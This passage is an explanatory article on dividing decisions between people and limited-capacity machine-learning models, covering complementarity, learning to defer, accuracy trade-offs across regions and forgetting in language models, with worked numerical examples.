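# Dividing decisions between people and limited-capacity models

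## People and models as decision-makers with different strengths

Some decisions come in long runs of similar cases, such as whether an eye photograph shows disease, whether an applicant will repay a loan, or which colleague a caller wants to reach. A trained person can decide such cases, and often so can a machine-learning model, a program fitted to past examples so that it can turn a description of a case into an answer. An organisation that has both must settle which cases each should decide. A person and a model tend to fail on different cases. Their average error rates don't show this, though they may seem enough to choose between the simplest policies, which give every case to the person or every case to the model.

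Doctors check for diabetic retinopathy, for example, which is damage that high blood sugar does to the blood vessels of the retina. They examine photographs of the back of the eye and decide whether the patient needs a specialist. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) compared individual doctors with a neural network on photographs that several doctors had discussed and graded together. The doctors erred on about 5.5% of the photographs and the network on about 4%. But a doctor was less likely to err than the network on about 5% of the photographs, and the network made no errors on roughly 40%.

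In a hypothetical example, a doctor and a program each grade the same 1,000 photographs, of which 800 are sharp and 200 are blurred. The doctor misgrades 5% of the sharp ones and 10% of the blurred ones, which makes 40 + 20 = 60 mistakes, or 6%. The program misgrades 1% of the sharp ones and 20% of the blurred ones, which makes 8 + 40 = 48 mistakes, or 4.8%. The program makes fewer mistakes overall but twice as many on blurred photographs. If the program grades only the sharp photographs and the doctor grades the blurred ones, they make 8 + 20 = 28 mistakes, or 2.8%.

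### Terms

The *feature space* is the set of all case descriptions the model can take as input. For the grading program, it is every possible photograph in the format the program accepts. A *region* is a part of the feature space, such as the blurred photographs above, whose cases are alike enough to share one error rate for the person and one for the model.

Real regions are seldom labelled, so someone has to find them. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, found them for pathologists who had searched lymph-node slides for breast cancer under time pressure. They fitted a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about a slide's features, to the pathologists' errors. Using just two features, the tree picked out a tenth of the slides that held over 68% of their mistakes. The set had only 127 slides, so that tenth is about 13 slides and the exact share is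 uncertain.

*Loss* is a number that measures how bad a decision is. If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the average loss is the error rate. Scoring can also reflect how serious each mistake is. In one version of their experiment, Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm. *Capacity* is how rich a set of rules a model can represent. A model that can only draw a straight line between healthy and diseased cases has less capacity than one that can draw a curve. A limited-capacity model cannot fit every region of the data at once.

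*Standalone accuracy* is the share of all cases the model would get right if it decided every one. For the invented program, it is 95.2%. *Team loss* is the average loss of the final decisions, whoever makes them, plus any penalty for human effort. Without that penalty, the divided work above has a team loss of 0.028. If each reading by a doctor counts as a hundredth of a mistake, 200 readings add the equivalent of two mistakes and raise the team loss to 0.030.

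*Complementarity* is the condition in which the team's loss is strictly lower than the person's alone and the model's alone. The division above meets this condition at either penalty per reading. If each reading instead adds a tenth of a mistake to the loss, the division no longer meets it, because the team's loss rises to 0.048, equal to the program's alone. Complementarity is also called "complementary team performance" or "human-AI synergy". *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cautions that nobody can measure complementarity directly until after the team has decided.

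### Why a model errs in a region

A program may misgrade a fifth of blurred photographs because its capacity is too small, because it was trained on too few blurred examples, or because the blur removed the detail needed to grade them. All three causes can produce the same error rate, but each needs a different fix.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a way to separate the causes. They wanted to know why models serve some groups of people worse than others, but their arithmetic works for any region. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. For any case there is then a typical answer (the majority vote of all these models, say) and a best possible answer, the one with the lowest expected loss given the inputs. The average error in a region splits into three parts:

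error = bias + variance + noise

Bias is the loss of the typical answer measured against the best possible one. Variance is the scatter of the individual models around their typical answer. Noise is what even the best possible answer gets wrong, because cases with identical inputs turn out differently. (With right-or-wrong scoring, variance and noise enter with weights that can be negative, since scatter around a wrong typical answer sometimes lands on the right one.)

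High bias indicates that the model class is too inflexible, and adding capacity fixes it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that is accurate only in small parts of the input space because the true relationship is curved. High variance in a region can be reduced by collecting more examples there. Adding capacity does not reduce variance and can increase it, because a flexible model trained on few examples also fits chance patterns in them. Wilder and colleagues note that builders restrict capacity for this reason, so a model's limited capacity is often a result of limited data.

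A more elaborate rule cannot remove the noise that comes from features a decision-maker doesn't observe. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a world of four yes-or-no features, which give 16 possible situations. A machine that observes only two of the features sorts these situations into four groups and must act the same way throughout each group. It could only do better by measuring another feature. People also miss some features. In the paper's driving example, the car's software may not have data on a large sports event nearby, and the driver may not know about a hidden driveway ahead.

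Whether an outcome is noise therefore depends on what information is available. An outcome that is unpredictable from the model's inputs may be easy to predict for someone with *side information*, which is evidence that the person has and the model does not. For example, a doctor who can examine the eye itself has side information when the model has only a blurred photograph. When a person does better because of side information, a bigger model with the same inputs will not close the gap, but a new input might.

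To find out which cause is at work, Chen and colleagues plot the error in a group against the number of training examples n. In their experiments it followed a curve of the form α·n^(−β) + δ. The first term is the error that more data can remove, and the floor δ is the remaining bias plus noise. Bias and noise are harder to separate, but noise does not depend on the model, so it cancels when two models with the same inputs are compared. The comparison can therefore reveal the difference in their bias even when the amount of noise is unknown.

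### How the strengths differ

These causes explain only the model's errors. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) compares people and models, drawing on psychology, machine learning and human-computer interaction. It groups their differences by the stage of a decision at which they arise: task definition, input, internal processing and output.

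A person and a model given the same task may have different objectives. Most models minimise an average loss, while a banker deciding on a loan may also care about keeping the client. Models also often predict a convenient stand-in for what people care about. Rastogi and colleagues cite a hospital tool that used the cost of patients' care to measure their need for it, which contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones. When objectives differ, comparing error rates means little until someone decides what counts as an error.

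People and models differ in both their inputs and their experience. A judge meets the defendant and a doctor sees the patient, which gives them information the model lacks. A model may learn from a vast number of past decisions by many people, but with only a fixed, narrow set of facts about each. A person has a lifetime of experience in many domains but has seen far fewer instances of the particular task.

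When processing information, people rely on beliefs about what causes what. This helps them learn from a handful of cases and handle unfamiliar ones better, but it also leads them to infer causes from too little data. Models are better at detecting small numerical differences and statistical patterns in large datasets, but they perform worse when new cases stop resembling old ones. People search for answers with quick rules of thumb, while models use heavy computation. The biases of people and models sometimes offset each other.

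A person often has more actions available than a model. Someone who screens calls about child maltreatment, for example, can phone others for more information, while a model may only be able to recommend whether to investigate. People give explanations that other people find meaningful, though these may not match how they decided. A model's computation can be traced step by step but is harder to make sense of. Neither people nor models are reliably good at stating their own uncertainty. People are also slower than models, and they sometimes judge the same case differently on different days.

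The taxonomy shows where differences may lie, but not how large they are. It also describes conventional predictive models better than large language models, which can learn a new task from a few examples and often give different answers to the same question. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser scheme with two sources of complementarity: *information asymmetry*, where the person and the model have different evidence, and *capability asymmetry*, where they process the same evidence differently. This scheme is easier to apply and matches the causes of model error (missing inputs for the first, capacity and data for the second), but it doesn't cover cases where the person and the model have different goals.

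### Who holds the choice

Different strengths are useful only if cases reach the right decision-maker. Three arrangements are common. In *deferral*, the system chooses which cases to send to a person, who then decides them. The rule that assigns each case is the *router*, which papers also call a rejector, query policy or triage policy. In *delegation*, the person chooses which cases to hand to the model and does not review its decisions, as when a driver switches to a self-driving mode. In *advice*, the person sees the model's output and makes the final decision. In a study of advice by Hemmer and colleagues, participants estimated house prices after seeing a model's estimate and a photograph of the house that the model had not received.

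Each arrangement requires different knowledge. A system that defers to a person has to predict, from the model's inputs, which cases the person will handle better. A person who delegates to a model has to guess how well it will do on a kind of case from what they can see of that case. A person who receives a model's advice has to judge whether a particular output is right, and people often judge badly. Hemmer and colleagues report that in the vast majority of studies with high-performing models, people did better with advice than without it but still did worse than the model alone.

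Rastogi and colleagues describe deferral, delegation and advice with one formula, in which the final decision is a weighted average of the person's and the model's decisions, with weights that sum to one for each case. Deferral and delegation allow only weights of 0 and 1, so any gain comes from assigning different cases to different deciders. Advice also allows the two decisions to be blended within a single case. In their simulations, where simple linear rules represented both the person and the model, blending mattered most when the two shared no features. As the overlap grew, the best combination moved towards giving each case entirely to either the person or the model.

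Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared ways of using AI predictions in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy they found automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added a negligible benefit beyond dividing the cases this way.

### From call transfer to learning to defer

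Work on explicit routing rules predates the current generation of models. Horvitz and Paek (2007), in *Complementary computing*, studied VoiceDialer, a speech system that handled internal directory calls at Microsoft and had to pick one name out of more than twenty thousand. In about 60,000 logged sessions, it connected 45% of callers to the right person; a quarter asked for an operator and 13% hung up. Horvitz and Paek trained models to predict, at each step of a call, how it would end and how long it would take. Their rule transfers the caller once the expected time left with the machine exceeds the expected time to wait for a receptionist and get help, so the right division depends on the length of the queue. In simulations on logged calls with no wait, the rule gave an early transfer to every caller they examined who had eventually asked for an operator. Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012),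 in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, applied the idea to Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies from images. Their system combined machine-vision features with the votes received so far and asked for another vote only when its expected value outweighed its cost. In a replay of the project's data, it reached the maximum accuracy with 47% of the volunteers' votes.

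Both systems used the automated component or the crowd largely as it was. Separate work on rejection learning trained models that could decline to answer, at a fixed penalty per refusal. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that penalty with the loss of the person who would decide the case instead, and called this *learning to defer*. The change matters when the person is weak on the cases where the model is unsure. If a model is poor at spotting unpigmented melanomas and the doctor is even worse, rejection learning passes those cases to the doctor, while learning to defer keeps them with the model. The two methods are equivalent only if the person is equally good on every case. In 2020, Wilder and colleagues trained the predictor and the router together, and Mozannar and Sontag introduced a consistent surrogate loss, which can be used in training in place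 of the team's error and whose minimum also minimises that error. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists later extensions, including several experts, routers fitted after the predictor, and experts not seen in training. As of November 2026, researchers are still extending these methods to cover more kinds of human behaviour. For example, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose skill changes over time.

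## Why a model that improves on some cases can get worse on others

Training looks for the rule with the lowest loss on past examples, among the rules the model can represent. If one of these rules is best on every kind of case, training can pick it without a trade-off. A limited-capacity model often can't represent such a rule, so a change that makes it better on some cases can make it worse on others.

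Let L₁(f) be the average loss of rule f in region 1, L₂(f) its average loss in region 2, and so on. Training picks the rule that minimises

w₁L₁(f) + w₂L₂(f) + … + wₖLₖ(f)

The weights w are positive and add up to one. By default each region's weight is its share of the training cases, so training favours common cases. A builder can raise a region's weight by multiplying the loss on its cases or by adding more of them to the training data.

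A rule is *Pareto optimal* when no other rule in the set lowers the loss in one region without raising it in another. The losses of all the Pareto-optimal rules make up the *Pareto front*, or frontier. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) describes the front as a trade-off curve on which practitioners can aim for the point that suits their purpose. The paper is about multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks, but the same reasoning applies here if each region counts as a task.

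The rule with the lowest weighted loss is always on the frontier, because a rule that did better in one region and no worse elsewhere would have a lower weighted loss. If a builder raises one region's weight and retrains, that region's loss will fall or stay the same. If it falls, the loss in at least one other region must rise, since otherwise the old rule would not have been on the frontier.

### Three regions and one cut

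In a hypothetical example, a model sees one measurement per case, so each case is a point on a line. The left region holds 40% of the cases, all truly negative. The middle holds 35%, all positive, and the right holds 25%, all negative. The model can either make one cut, calling cases on one side positive and cases on the other negative, or give every case the same answer. Getting every case right would take two cuts, one at each edge of the middle region.

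Rule A cuts between left and middle and labels everything to the right of the cut positive, so it is wrong only on the right. Rule B cuts between middle and right and labels everything to the left of the cut positive, so it is wrong only on the left. "Always negative" is wrong only in the middle. These three rules form the frontier, because any other one-cut rule makes all the mistakes of one of them and more.

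With the default weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, training picks rule A, which has the lowest error at 25%. Suppose the builder wants better results on the right and raises the weight of right-hand mistakes. The model changes only when each one counts more than 1.4 times as much as a mistake elsewhere (0.35 ÷ 0.25). "Always negative" then has the lowest weighted error, so the model stops failing on the whole right region and starts failing on the whole middle region, even though the builder never changed the middle's weight. To get rule B, the builder would have to make each left-hand mistake count less than five-eighths as much as a mistake elsewhere.

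A person who decides the same cases errs on 5% of the left, 40% of the middle and 30% of the right. That comes to 2% + 14% + 7.5% = 23.5% of all cases. Suppose the person takes over whichever region the model fails on:

| Rule | Region where it errs | Model's error alone | Person's error rate in that region | Team's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 25% | 30% | 7.5% |
| B | Left | 40% | 5% | 2% |
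| Always negative | Middle | 35% | 40% | 14% |

Rule B is the least accurate of the three rules on its own but makes the best team. The team makes mistakes only where the person errs in the region that the model leaves to them, so the best model leaves the region that the person handles best. Standalone accuracy depends only on the size of the region where a rule fails, not on how well the person handles that region.

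Suppose an organisation uses rule B, with the person deciding cases in the left region, and later switches to rule A because its standalone accuracy is 75% rather than 60%. If the router stays the same, the person still decides the left cases and makes errors on 2% of all cases. Rule A now decides the right cases and gets all of them wrong, which adds 25%. The team errs on 27% of cases, more than the person would alone. Moving the person to the right region reduces the error to 7.5%, which is still almost four times what it was before the switch. Rule B also has a drawback when the person chooses whether to rely on the model, since someone who sees a model fail on easy cases may stop using it.

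The trade-off came from limiting the model to one cut. With two cuts, the model can label the left negative, the middle positive and the right negative. It then makes no mistakes, whatever the weights, and the person has nothing to add.

Wilder and colleagues observed such a trade-off on the lymph-node slides. Training a model for the team cut the model's error from 29% to zero in the region where the pathologists made most of their mistakes, but raised it in a region where they were almost perfect.

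### The same trade-off in gradients

Neural networks learn by many small adjustments to their *parameters*, the numbers that determine their output. For each region, the *gradient* g lists how steeply that region's loss rises as each parameter increases. A training step for region i moves the parameters a small distance against gᵢ. *Recon* (2023) derives what this step does to the loss in another region j, for a step size α:

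change in Lⱼ ≈ −α (gᵢ · gⱼ)

If the two gradients are less than a right angle apart, their dot product gᵢ · gⱼ is positive and the step that helps region i also helps region j. If they are more than a right angle apart, the product is negative and the step harms region j. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) calls such gradients *conflicting*.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, a score c that it gives to every case. The correct score is 0 in region 1 and 1 in region 2, and the losses are c² and (1 − c)². With equal weights, the best score is 0.5, which gives each region a loss of 0.25. At that score the slopes are +1 and −1, so the gradients conflict. A step of size 0.1 for region 1 moves c to 0.4, which lowers region 1's loss to 0.16 and raises region 2's to 0.36. If the builder gives region 2 a weight of 0.8, the best score becomes 0.8 and the losses become 0.64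 and 0.04. If the model had a separate score for each region, the dot product of the gradients would be zero, and both losses could fall to zero.

When training on two regions converges, their weighted gradients sum to zero: w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ = 0. Either both gradients are zero and no small step improves performance on either region, or they point in opposite directions and any small step that improves performance on one region worsens it on the other.

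Conflicts earlier in training are less informative. *Gradient Surgery* removes them by deleting the part of one task's gradient that opposes another's, and it reports substantially better learning. But *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted the conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training and found that their number did not correlate well with the model's performance. This is probably because two regions can require different next steps even when the same final parameters would work well for both.

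### How much capacity removes the trade-off

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out exactly when the frontier collapses to a single point for a simple linear network. The network has a shared layer of q units, followed by a separate output for each of k tasks. If q is at least k, every task can reach its lowest loss at the same time, so the frontier is a single point and any choice of task weights leads to it. If q is smaller than k, the shared layer cannot hold everything the tasks need, and which tasks do well depends on the weights. The frontier also collapses to a single point in nonlinear networks that are wide enough.

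Hu and colleagues also proved that adjusting the weights does not always reach every point on the frontier, and that the missed points tend to be the balanced ones. Suppose a model can represent three rules, whose losses in two regions are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The balanced rule is Pareto optimal, because each of the others is worse than it in one region. Yet its weighted loss is 0.6 under any weights that sum to 1, while the better of the two lopsided rules has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. Training on a weighted sum will therefore always pick a lopsided rule. This may do little harm in a team, since a person can cover the region where the model does badly.

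Accounting for the person during training also matters less as the model's capacity grows. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) proved a bound on the performance lost by ignoring the person, and that bound shrinks as capacity increases.

### Networks that fit all their training data

Many modern networks have enough parameters to get every training example correct. When they do, importance weights have no training errors to move from one region to another. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether the weights still matter in such networks. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and weighted the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000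 passes through the data, the effect was gone. For each of 17 weightings, they took the majority vote of nine networks with different random starts, and on average 82% of these votes agreed about a given test image. Individual networks that differed only in their random start agreed 78% of the time. The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases.

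The explanation comes from theory about simpler, linear networks. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training pushes the boundary between the classes towards the position farthest from the nearest examples on either side. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on how heavily each one is weighted. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later formally explained the fading effect for deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

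Giving some examples more weight does change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Under ordinary training, it could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but could not tell the rare ones apart until step 183. With higher weights on the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In the simplified model they used to explain this result, both kinds of training end in the same place, so the weights matter only if training stops early.

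A network that makes no training errors can still do badly on new cases in some regions. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. This made no difference at first, because the training loss was already close to zero in every group. The poor results came from weak generalisation, which corresponds to variance, as described earlier, rather than bias. When they penalised large parameter values more strongly or stopped training early, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points while average accuracy stayed high. Both measures keep the network from fitting every example, so the choice of which group to favour matters again.

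The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to whether it faces a trade-off. A large network behaves like a limited-capacity model if its builder constrains it to prevent overfitting or retrains only a small part of it. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting when only a network's last layer is retrained, with too few adjustable parameters to fit all the data. A builder who wants to shift a network's accuracy towards the cases it will decide should first check whether it still makes errors on its training data. If it makes none, changing the loss weights and training to the end may achieve nothing.

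### Language models that run short of capacity

Small language models usually train on far more text than they can store. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that such models hold 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters holds at most about 3 megabytes. They trained models of this size on mixtures of English and Spanish until the models stopped improving, using up to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). No mixture gave a low loss on both languages. As the share of Spanish rose, the Spanish loss fell and the English loss rose, tracing a frontier.

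Changes along a frontier can be abrupt in language models, as in the three-region example. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies and counted how many biographical facts the models could recall. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the training text, and about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Below the threshold, longer training barely helped. With a 20% share of biographies, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

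Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing training to packing a knapsack, where each unit of capacity is best used wherever it reduces the total loss most. While biographies are rare, storing one reduces the loss less than learning a little more about web text, so the model stores hardly any. Once the biographies' share of the training data or the model's size passes a threshold, storing them reduces the loss more. A small model can therefore use almost none of its capacity for a rare kind of case, and a test on a small model may not predict how a larger one will do.

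Experiments that add languages to a model's training can separate the effects of capacity and data more cleanly. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Adding languages raised the loss on each language, but less so in larger models. When a fixed amount of training is divided among more languages, however, the model also sees less of each one, so the higher loss could reflect a shortage of data. Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, avoided this problem by keeping the data and computation per language constant. They used models that read text as images. With 86 million parameters, going from 4 to 16 languages lowered the scores on the original four on all five benchmarks. A model with 307 million parameters, trained on the same 16 languages,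 more than made up for this drop. It scored 79.6 on a set of English tests, compared with 73.3 for the smaller model.

*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) found a similar decline in a task that converts informal spelling to standard spelling. With twelve languages, performance fell by about 40% even though the training data grew with each language, and by about 52% when the total stayed fixed. The experiment does not show whether the cause was fewer parameters per language, less training on each, or interference between them.

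Some additions do no harm. Longpre and colleagues found that training on some related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, improves a model's performance on the others, and that languages with a shared script interfere less. Regions with a common structure can share capacity. The trade-off can also disappear in fairly small models. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) added languages during later training and reported a clear decline only in its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and only on a task that involved calling software functions. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters showed no such decline.

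Specialised models give less direct evidence. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared small models trained by *distillation*, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. From 3 billion parameters upwards, models that learned step-by-step reasoning from mathematics beat general-purpose reasoning models on open-ended maths. They did worse on general tasks, especially at small sizes, and the gap had only partly closed by 14 billion parameters. Models that learned from the same mathematical material without the step-by-step reasoning showed no such loss, so the loss came from the reasoning format rather than the subject matter.

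*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) also found that when it specialised language models in human cognition, larger models could keep their old abilities alongside the new ones, while smaller models faced a harder trade-off. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) reports that adjusting every parameter harmed models with fewer than 500 million parameters but was workable above a billion. It attributes the harm in the smallest models to unstable training, which is a different problem from having too little capacity to hold both sets of abilities.

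### Skills lost in later training

A model can lose general ability after specialisation without having run out of capacity. Most specialised language models start as general ones and then go through *fine-tuning*, a further round of training on narrower data. Fine-tuning on new cases alone gives every old region a weight of zero in the weighted sum, so the parameters can drift to a rule that is bad in the old regions even if the model could represent a rule that is good in both. This is called *forgetting*. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning cut scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. Forgetting can also spoil answers within the specialty, for example when a model fine-tuned on maths can no longer follow an instruction to write its solution in lowercase letters.

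One way to tell forgetting from a capacity limit is to put the old cases back into the loss. Marek and colleagues minimised L_new + λL_old, where λ sets the weight of the old cases. They did not need the original training data, because a language model can generate text that resembles it. In one test, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, it forgot each task as it learned the next. When it also trained on examples it had generated, it retained all four.

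They then compared two models as each learned Spanish under a penalty for changing its predictions on old text. The first, trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, had capacity to spare and improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter and was nearly full, so it could learn more Spanish only by losing English, however strong the penalty. Most of these models had no more than 46 million parameters, but the penalty also removed almost all the forgetting when a model with a billion parameters learned a language for designing computer chips.

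The training procedure also affects how much a model forgets. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) took smaller steps on batches with high loss. This reduced forgetting by 93% on average, with accuracy on the new task close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Changing the step size adds no capacity, so the models in those experiments must have had enough capacity to keep most of what ordinary fine-tuning made them lose.

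A skill that seems lost may also be easy to restore. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter model that had trained on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, in which a computer checks each proof. The original model made correct calls to software tools 89.4% of the time on a standard test, and the specialised one almost never did. After the specialised model trained on just 100 examples of tool use, all from mathematics, its score on that test rose to 83.8%. The share of problems it solved rose from 21.5% to 25.8% on one set of proofs and fell from 84.0% to 82.0% on another. With 18,000 examples, the model scored above its starting point on both sets of proofs, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the loss of tool use.

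Chung and colleagues had first tried to restore tool use by blending the specialised model's parameters with the original's. As tool use recovered, accuracy on proofs fell. Blending worked better for the medical models in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), where all eight blended models matched or beat the originals' average on general tests.

Some specialised models lose almost none of their general ability even without such repairs. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) trained models with 8 and 12 billion parameters on German law, and their general scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) trained models to test hypotheses more thoroughly, and their accuracy on school maths problems changed by at most 2%. It fell slightly in an 8-billion-parameter model and did not fall in one with 32 billion.

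## When dividing the work beats both the person and the model

Under perfect allocation, an organisation knows how often the person and the model err in every region, and gives each region to whichever does better there. Real divisions fall short of this, but it shows the most that dividing the work could gain.

Let pᵢ be region i's share of all cases, aᵢ the model's average loss there and hᵢ the person's. Over all cases, the model's loss is A = Σ pᵢaᵢ and the person's is H = Σ pᵢhᵢ. Under perfect allocation,

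team loss = Σ pᵢ · min(aᵢ, hᵢ)

To find the gain over the model, subtract this from A. Regions that the model keeps contribute nothing to the difference, and each region that the person takes over contributes pᵢ(aᵢ − hᵢ). The gain over the person works the same way:

gain over the model = Σ pᵢ · max(aᵢ − hᵢ, 0)

gain over the person = Σ pᵢ · max(hᵢ − aᵢ, 0)

No term in either sum can be negative, so the first sum is positive exactly when the person is strictly better in some region, and the second is positive exactly when the model is strictly better in some region. Complementarity requires both sums to be positive. A person who is much worse than the model overall can still improve the team if the person is better in at least one region.

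In the earlier example of 1,000 eye photographs, the doctor was 10 points better on the blurred fifth and the program was 4 points better on the rest. Giving the blurred photographs to the doctor and the rest to the program is therefore 2 points better overall than using the program alone and 3.2 points better than using the doctor alone.

The smaller of two numbers equals their average minus half the distance between them, so the team's loss can also be written as

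team loss = (A + H)/2 − ½ · Σ pᵢ|aᵢ − hᵢ|

If the average losses of the person and the model stay fixed, the team improves as their losses within regions differ more. A less accurate model can make a better team if it widens those gaps enough, which is why the least accurate rule produced the best team in the three-region example.

Human effort reduces the gain over the model. If each case sent to the person adds c to the loss, sending region i to the person lowers the loss only if aᵢ − hᵢ is larger than c, and the gain becomes Σ pᵢ · max(aᵢ − hᵢ − c, 0). This is why counting each reading as a tenth of a mistake cancelled the gain on the blurred photographs.

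The gain also depends on how finely the cases are divided into regions. Suppose half of the blurred photographs are also dark. The program misgrades 5% of the dark ones and 35% of the others, while the doctor misgrades 15% of the dark ones and 5% of the others. Their averages for blurred photographs are still 20% and 10%. But if the program grades the dark ones and the doctor grades the other blurred ones, the team makes 8 + 5 + 5 = 18 mistakes instead of 28. Splitting a region never makes perfect allocation worse, because the same decision-maker can always keep both parts.

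### Imperfect allocation

In practice some cases go to the wrong decision-maker. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, describe such teams with two assumptions. The first is that the team's loss in a region depends only on the person's loss and the model's loss there. If the person errs on 3% of cases and the model on 5% in each of two regions, the team must do equally well in both. The second is that the team's loss in a region lies somewhere between the person's and the model's. Together these mean that the team's loss in region i has the form

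(1 − wᵢ)aᵢ + wᵢhᵢ

where the weight wᵢ is between 0 and 1 and says how much the outcome depends on the person. When a router divides the cases, wᵢ is the fraction of the region's cases that the person decides, as long as those cases are typical of the region. Perfect allocation sets wᵢ to 1 where the person is better and to 0 elsewhere, and no other choice of weights gives a lower loss.

Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity is impossible under several conditions. If the person's loss is the same in every region and so is the model's, there is nothing to sort, and the team's loss lies between A and H. If the model is at least as good as the person in every region, involving the person cannot lower the loss anywhere, and the same holds with the roles reversed. (It follows that a team that beats both cannot improve on the person in every region.)

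A fixed weight also rules out complementarity. If w is the same for every case, the team's loss is (1 − w)A + wH, which again lies between the two averages. This applies to an organisation that sends a random 30% of its cases to a person, however different the person and the model are.

The result for fixed weights is a special case of a result about convex rules. A combining rule is convex if applying it to the average of two pairs of losses never gives a higher result than applying it to each pair and averaging the results. For such a rule, the team's average loss is at least what the rule would give in a single region with losses A and H, which is at least the smaller of A and H by the second assumption. Always following the worse party is a convex rule, but always following the better one is convex only in trivial cases, so the proof generally does not cover it.

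Three scenarios from the same paper show how much the weights matter. Doctors and a model grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and the loss is how many grades off they are. The patients are split evenly between two regions. In every scenario, the doctors' average loss is 0.75, the model's is 0.50, and the average weight on the doctors is 0.5. The last column adds the loss under perfect allocation.

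| Scenario | Doctors' loss, regions 1 and 2 | Model's loss, regions 1 and 2 | Weight on doctors, regions 1 and 2 | Team loss | Perfect allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.275 |

In scenario 1, the doctors rely on themselves where they are weak and on the model where it is weak, and the team does worse than either would alone. In scenario 2, most of the weight is in the right place, but the team still does worse than the model. The doctors are worse than the model by 0.65 in region 1 and better by only 0.15 in region 2, so putting weight on their judgment in region 1 reduces the team's performance by over four times as much as the same weight raises it in region 2. With a weight of 0.75 on the doctors in region 2, the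 team would beat the model only if their weight in region 1 fell below about 0.17. Scenario 3 keeps the weights of scenario 2 but makes the performance of both the doctors and the model more uneven across the regions. The doctors' advantage in region 2 grows to 0.45, which is enough to offset the misplaced weight in region 1.

Donahue and colleagues express the general condition as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The team's loss exceeds the model's by the average of wᵢ(hᵢ − aᵢ). The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus their covariance, which gives

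team loss = A + (H − A) · w̄ − Cov(w, a − h)

Here w̄ is the average weight on the person. The first two terms give the team's score if the weight were the same everywhere, which is 0.625 in all three scenarios. The covariance is large when the person gets more weight in regions where the model does badly compared with them. If the model is better on average, the team beats both exactly when the covariance is larger than (H − A) · w̄. This means the person's weight must follow their relative strength closely enough to make up for their being weaker overall. The covariance must exceed 0.125 in these scenarios, and it is −0.16, 0.10 and 0.175, so the team beats both only in the third.

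The amount to make up shrinks as w̄ shrinks, so even a person who is far weaker than the model can help by taking a few well-chosen cases.

### Cases that are hard for both

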